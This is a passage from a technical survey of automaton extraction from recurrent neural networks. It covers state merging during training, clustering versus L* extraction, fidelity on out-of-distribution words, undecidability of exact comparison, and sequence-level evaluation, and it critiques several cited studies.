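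A single state can also be split across several clusters. When Muškardin and colleagues built networks directly from automata, the hidden vectors formed a cluster for each combination of state and latest symbol. A DFA with four states and two symbols can therefore produce eight clusters. Minimisation later merges the surplus ones, but only if the user allowed for enough clusters at the start.

### How an automaton forms during training

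Gradient descent only reduces errors on the training words, so it is not obvious why a network should form discrete states that also work on much longer words. To find out, in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. Their main network had one layer of 100 units and learned parity from all binary words of up to ten symbols. After training, it was also correct on words of up to 10,000 symbols.

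The extraction method assigns each word a state, and two words can share a state if they lead to the same hidden vector. The network responds identically to all later symbols when it starts from identical vectors, so Kolen's warning about vectors that are merely close does not apply.

Before training, the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training word, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, which made the automaton finite, and the error on longer words dropped at all lengths at once.

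Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose that two words need the same output and that the network already gets one of them right. If training moves the hidden vector of the other word closer to the first, its output also moves towards the correct value, because similar vectors produce similar outputs. Merging the vectors can therefore be the fastest way to reduce the error. In their simplified model, two words merge if they need the same output after every continuation in the training data and if

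C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here m is the length of the shorter word, n the length of the shortest continuation, N the number of continuations, and C a constant that depends on the architecture. G measures how much the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden vectors at each step, and is below 1 when the initial weights are small. For a given N, longer words therefore merge more easily.

The condition also predicts when merging fails. With too little training data or large initial weights, the network kept its tree of memorised answers and scored about 50%, which is chance, on 30 test words of 100 symbols. With more data and smaller initial weights, it scored 100%. Every network in this comparison had learned its training set, so the training error did not show which ones had only memorised it.

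Even the successful network's automaton had far more than two states, because many equivalent words never merged into the same state. Minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. An extracted automaton can therefore look complicated even when the network computes something simple, and an unminimised one reflects how training went more than the rule the network learned.

Van Rossem and Saxe also claim that a finite learned automaton must be correct if the training data contain every word no longer than the number of states in the task automaton, which is two for parity. This is wrong, because an automaton that counts 1s modulo 11 and answers "even" when the remainder is even makes no errors on words of up to ten symbols but calls a word of eleven 1s even. The required word length also depends on the size of the learned automaton. The mistake does not affect their experimental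 result, because minimisation showed directly that the learned automaton computes parity.

Parity is also a favourable task because its two states have different outputs. In the DFA for "some a is immediately followed by b", q0 and q1 both reject, so only continuations can distinguish them, and the training data contain no continuations of words of the maximum length. Van Rossem and Saxe nevertheless report similar results for tasks from randomly generated automata and for a network with tanh units. In a one-layer transformer that learned modular subtraction, they found no clear merging in the hidden vectors, though the attention patterns did merge.

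### Different networks, grammars and settings

Even if a network has discrete states, an extraction method can miss them. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens with k-means clustering. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, they trained ten second-order networks that differed in their initial hidden values. They then extracted automata from each network, one for every number of clusters from 3 to 15. They counted an extraction as a success if the automaton correctly classified all test words of 3 to 15 symbols.

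On average, 75% of the 130 extractions per grammar succeeded, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Some failures on grammar 3 were unavoidable because its correct DFA has five states, and 20 of the extractions used only three or four clusters. Extraction worked with a wider range of cluster counts on larger networks. On grammar 3, networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct automaton for most settings.

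If vectors in the same cluster move to different clusters on the same symbol, Wang and colleagues keep the most frequent transition and discard the others. This always produces a DFA, even when a cluster mixes several states, but it hides the evidence of that mixing. Reporting the share of discarded transitions would alert readers to such clusters.

The follow-up by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared second-order networks with ordinary (Elman) networks, LSTMs, GRUs and MI-RNNs, which approximate the multiplication in a second-order network. It used the same grammars, again with 130 extractions for each combination. To rank the grammars by difficulty, Wang and colleagues imagined all words of length N in random order and counted how often the correct answer changes from one word to the next. The entropy of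 a grammar is the logarithm (base 2) of this count divided by N, for large N:

| Grammars | Number of accepted words of length N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | grows no faster than a power of N | 0 |
| 3, 4 | grows like bᴺ, with b below 2 | between 0 and 1 (about 0.88 for grammar 4) |
| 5, 6 | a fixed share of all words | 1 |

Extraction from the Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs failed to produce the correct DFA on grammars 5 and 6, although all the networks had learned their training sets perfectly. Second-order networks gave the best results throughout. Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about the MI-RNNs, reporting in one passage that extraction failed on grammar 5 and in another that it produced the correct DFA.

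Entropy is at best part of the explanation. It depends only on how many words a grammar accepts, so "the word ends with 0" has entropy 1 as well, although a network has to remember only one symbol to recognise it. Wang and colleagues' other measure, the average number of symbols one must change to reverse the answer, is also 1 for both languages, so it does not help. Unlike "the word ends with 0", grammars 5 and 6 require counting.

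Wang and colleagues suggest that the states of LSTMs and GRUs may not be separate regions of the hidden space. This is doubtful because Muškardin and colleagues found separable vectors in well-trained networks of these types, and Weiss and colleagues used L* to extract the correct DFA for grammar 5 from a GRU. The limit of 15 clusters may be a simpler explanation, because a network can have many redundant states.

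Dave and colleagues tested stability across ten random seeds. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MI-RNNs on the Tomita grammars and on four languages of balanced brackets, then compared L* with two clustering methods. They give the number of networks as 3,600 in one place and 3,200 in another. The seed often affected the networks' own accuracy, before any extraction. On Tomita grammar 6, with six hidden units, the standard deviation of that accuracy was 0 percentage points for second-order networks, 16 for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs and 26 for MI-RNNs.

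For fully trained networks, L* and clustering produced automata that were similarly accurate on the Tomita grammars but very different in size. On grammar 5, whose DFA has four states, L* returned automata with more than 200 states for some seeds, while clustering mostly stayed below ten. Dave and colleagues count this against L*, although L* adds states only where the network's outputs differ. The automata with more than 200 states therefore prove that those networks do not recognise grammar 5 exactly, which clustering did not reveal.

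The comparison on partly trained networks has a similar problem. Dave and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy passed 85%, then judged the extracted automata by their accuracy on the language, although a faithful automaton would repeat the network's errors. For clustering, but not for L*, they also extracted five automata from each network and kept the one that did best on the validation labels. This selection favours the intended language over the network's actual behaviour.

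On the bracket languages, by contrast, some of the automata L* extracted did worse than chance, and Dave and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the counterexamples supplied at the start. No finite automaton is correct for these languages, so the choice of examples helps determine which approximation L* reaches. Separating the effects of the method from those of the network would require repeating the extraction on the same network, as Mayr did, getting six different automata from 20 runs on one LSTM.

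### Words outside the test set

A fidelity score averages over the test words, but the network may receive quite different words in use. Suppose a word w has probability P(w) in the test distribution and Q(w) in use. If Q(w) is at most M times P(w) for every word, the automaton's error in use is at most M times its error under the test distribution.

M can be very large. If the test draws random ten-symbol words over a, b and c, the word aaaaaaaaaa comes up on average once in 59,049 draws. If a stuck sensor makes this word 1% of the inputs in use, M is about 590, and a 5% bound on test error gives no useful bound on error in use. To guarantee at most 5% error in use, the test error would have to be below 0.0085%, which by Mayr and Yovine's formula takes about 43,600 words in the first round instead of 74. If some words occur only in use, as is usual with long words, no M exists and the test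 gives no guarantee for them.

The 2017 experiments by Wang and colleagues contain an extreme example. They trained networks for different numbers of passes on words of up to 15 symbols and then also tested them on 100,000 words of 200 symbols. (They label the figures as errors, but their discussion shows that these are accuracies.)

| Grammar | Training passes | Network, up to 15 symbols | Network, 200 symbols | Extracted DFA, 200 symbols |
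|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 70 | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a DFA classifies every test word correctly, its agreement with the network equals the network's accuracy. After 70 passes on grammar 4, the network and its DFA agreed on all the short test words but on only 0.8% of the long ones. This DFA therefore misdescribes the network's behaviour on almost all the long words, although Wang and colleagues present such results as a strength of extraction.

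The DFA's score on the long words is also weak evidence. Grammar 4 forbids 000, and fewer than one in ten million random 200-symbol words avoids it. The right answer is nearly always "reject", so an automaton that rejects everything would also score 100%. The network must have accepted nearly every word.

The same imbalance probably explains another of their findings. Two networks with nine hidden units made no errors on short words, while the automata extracted from them were wrong on 7% of these words for grammar 3 and 2% for grammar 4. On longer words, the networks became less accurate and the faulty automata more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest using such automata to process long sequences, but the automata would predict the networks' answers less accurately as the words got longer.

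### Limits on exact comparison

An exact comparison of the network with the automaton would not require choosing test words, but for some classes of network no algorithm can make one. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied first-order recurrent language models whose weights are exact fractions. These models assign a weight to every word by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols and of the end of the word. A model is consistent if the weights of all words add up to 1.

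| Question | Models covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model and a probabilistic or weighted automaton give every word the same weight? | general, one hidden layer of ReLU units | undecidable |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | the same | no algorithm can compute it |
| Does any word accepted by a given DFA have at least a given weight? | the same | undecidable |
| Do they give the same weights on a finite set of words? | the same | EXP-hard |
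| What is the largest difference in weight for any word, to within a chosen error? | consistent, any computable activation function | decidable |
| What is that difference on a finite set of words? | the same | NP-hard |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every model in the class. An EXP-hard problem needs exponential time in the worst case, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

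*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) proves the first result using Siegelmann and Sontag's construction of a Turing machine inside a recurrent network. The proof compares a network with an automaton that has a single state, in which it stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise writes another a. The network simulates a Turing machine as it reads more a's, and keeps the same probabilities as the automaton unless the machine halts. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. The result for distances follows because a distance of zero means that the two are equivalent.

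The largest difference is decidable for consistent models because the weights they assign to words add up to 1. An algorithm can list words until the remaining ones have a total weight below ε in both the model and the automaton. The two weights of any remaining word then differ by less than ε, so the algorithm only needs to compare the listed words. Networks with tanh units are always consistent because their hidden values are bounded, which keeps the probability of ending the word above some positive number. But Marzouk and de la Higuera note from earlier work that consistency is undecidable for ReLU networks.

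The list of words can also be too long to check in practice. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all binary words of 30 symbols, the list has about a billion words. For the NP-hardness proof, Marzouk and de la Higuera treat a binary word as an assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula, so that finding the largest difference would show whether the formula can be satisfied. They say the proof extends easily to LSTMs and finite-precision networks.

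The undecidability results depend on unlimited precision. Precision is finite on real hardware, so an algorithm could in principle always compare the network with an automaton, but there are usually far too many states to examine. The results also concern whole classes of networks, and a particular network may be easy to check, like the one-unit network that remembers whether a 1 has occurred.

### The size of the networks

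Weiss and colleagues extracted complete automata from two-layer GRUs with up to 500 units per layer and more than two million weights. These seem to be among the largest recurrent networks from which anyone has extracted a complete automaton. Their search for counterexamples provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the automata are equivalent to the networks. The LSTMs that LEXR explained with formulas were far smaller, with 30 hidden units in total.

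Later extraction experiments have not generally used larger networks. Dave and colleagues kept theirs small, with at most 20 hidden units for grammar 5, because a network with more weights than training words may memorise its data. The automata that Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues extracted from large language models are incomplete because they cover only restricted output.

The number of weights in a network poorly predicts how hard extraction will be. With L*, the number of queries depends on how many different histories the network distinguishes, and a small, badly trained network can distinguish hundreds. A larger network only makes each query slower.

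### Equivalent histories and next-step predictions

Another problem is that a network can predict the next step of a sequence well without keeping a coherent record of states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* illustrates this with a version of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that gives all seven columns equal probability at every step has no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, more than nine-tenths of the model's moves in a random game will be legal, because the columns fill up only near the end.

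The remedy is to compare the model's behaviour after pairs of histories, based on the idea behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem. For two different states, the true boundary consists of the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. The model's boundary consists of the continuations it allows after one history but not after the other. Recall is the share of the true boundary that also appears in the model's boundary, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct.

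The distinction test applies this to histories that lead to different states. The model with equal probabilities has a recall of zero for every such pair because it never rejects a move. The compression test uses histories that lead to the same state. In the Connect-4 example, the moves "column 1, column 2" and "column 2, column 1" leave the same number of discs in each column, so the same continuations are legal.

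Neither test is enough by itself. The model with equal probabilities passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike. A model that memorised every game separately could do well on the distinction test but fail the compression test by allowing different moves after equivalent histories.

The tests check only which continuations a model allows, so they do not count redundant hidden states, like those in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, as failures. For most language models, the result also depends on the cut-off chosen, below which a continuation counts as forbidden.

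Both tests require the true states, which are known for a board game but rarely for a network trained on real data. The states of an extracted DFA could be used instead. If two words reach the same DFA state, the network should give the same output for both whenever the same continuation is added to each. Any exception identifies exactly which DFA state is wrong. This would test whether the DFA describes the network accurately, but not whether the network performs the task correctly.

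### Whole sequences

In their 2026 survey, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues criticise scores for single time points. Such scores can hide violations of order, delay and causality. For example, a system might correctly identify a diagnosis, a treatment and an improvement but place them in the wrong order. The scores can also be misleading without any such violation. A system that is right at 99% of time points, with independent errors, gets only about 37% of 100-step sequences completely right.

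The opposite mistake is to count only the final answer, which can be correct even if earlier steps were wrong. Acceptors are especially easy to test at every step because each prefix of a word is itself a word, so a single run over 100 symbols lets a researcher compare the network and the automaton 100 times. Agreement at every step is much less likely to happen by chance than agreement at the end.

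A right-or-wrong score loses information when the prediction is a time interval, and other measures can give different scores for the same prediction. In one of the survey's examples, a model has to date a politician's party membership, which lasted from 1854 to 1870, and predicts 1863 to 1871. The two intervals share 7 of the 17 years they cover, which gives an overlap score of 0.41. A measure based on the errors at the start (nine years) and end (one year) gives 0.30. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues found no standard measure.

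They also criticise benchmarks for drawing most test cases from the periods covered in training, so that a system can succeed by interpolation. This resembles testing a network only on words no longer than those it was trained on. The remedies they discuss include changing the input, for example by shifting the time of an event, leaving it out, or swapping two events that lie close together.

Such changes are a good way to find unstable behaviour, but they can also change the correct answer, which has to be worked out again from the rule each time. Swapping two neighbouring symbols never changes the correct answer for parity, but it can for the rule "some a is immediately followed by b". The string ab satisfies this rule and ba does not, so a network that gives both the same answer is wrong about one of them.
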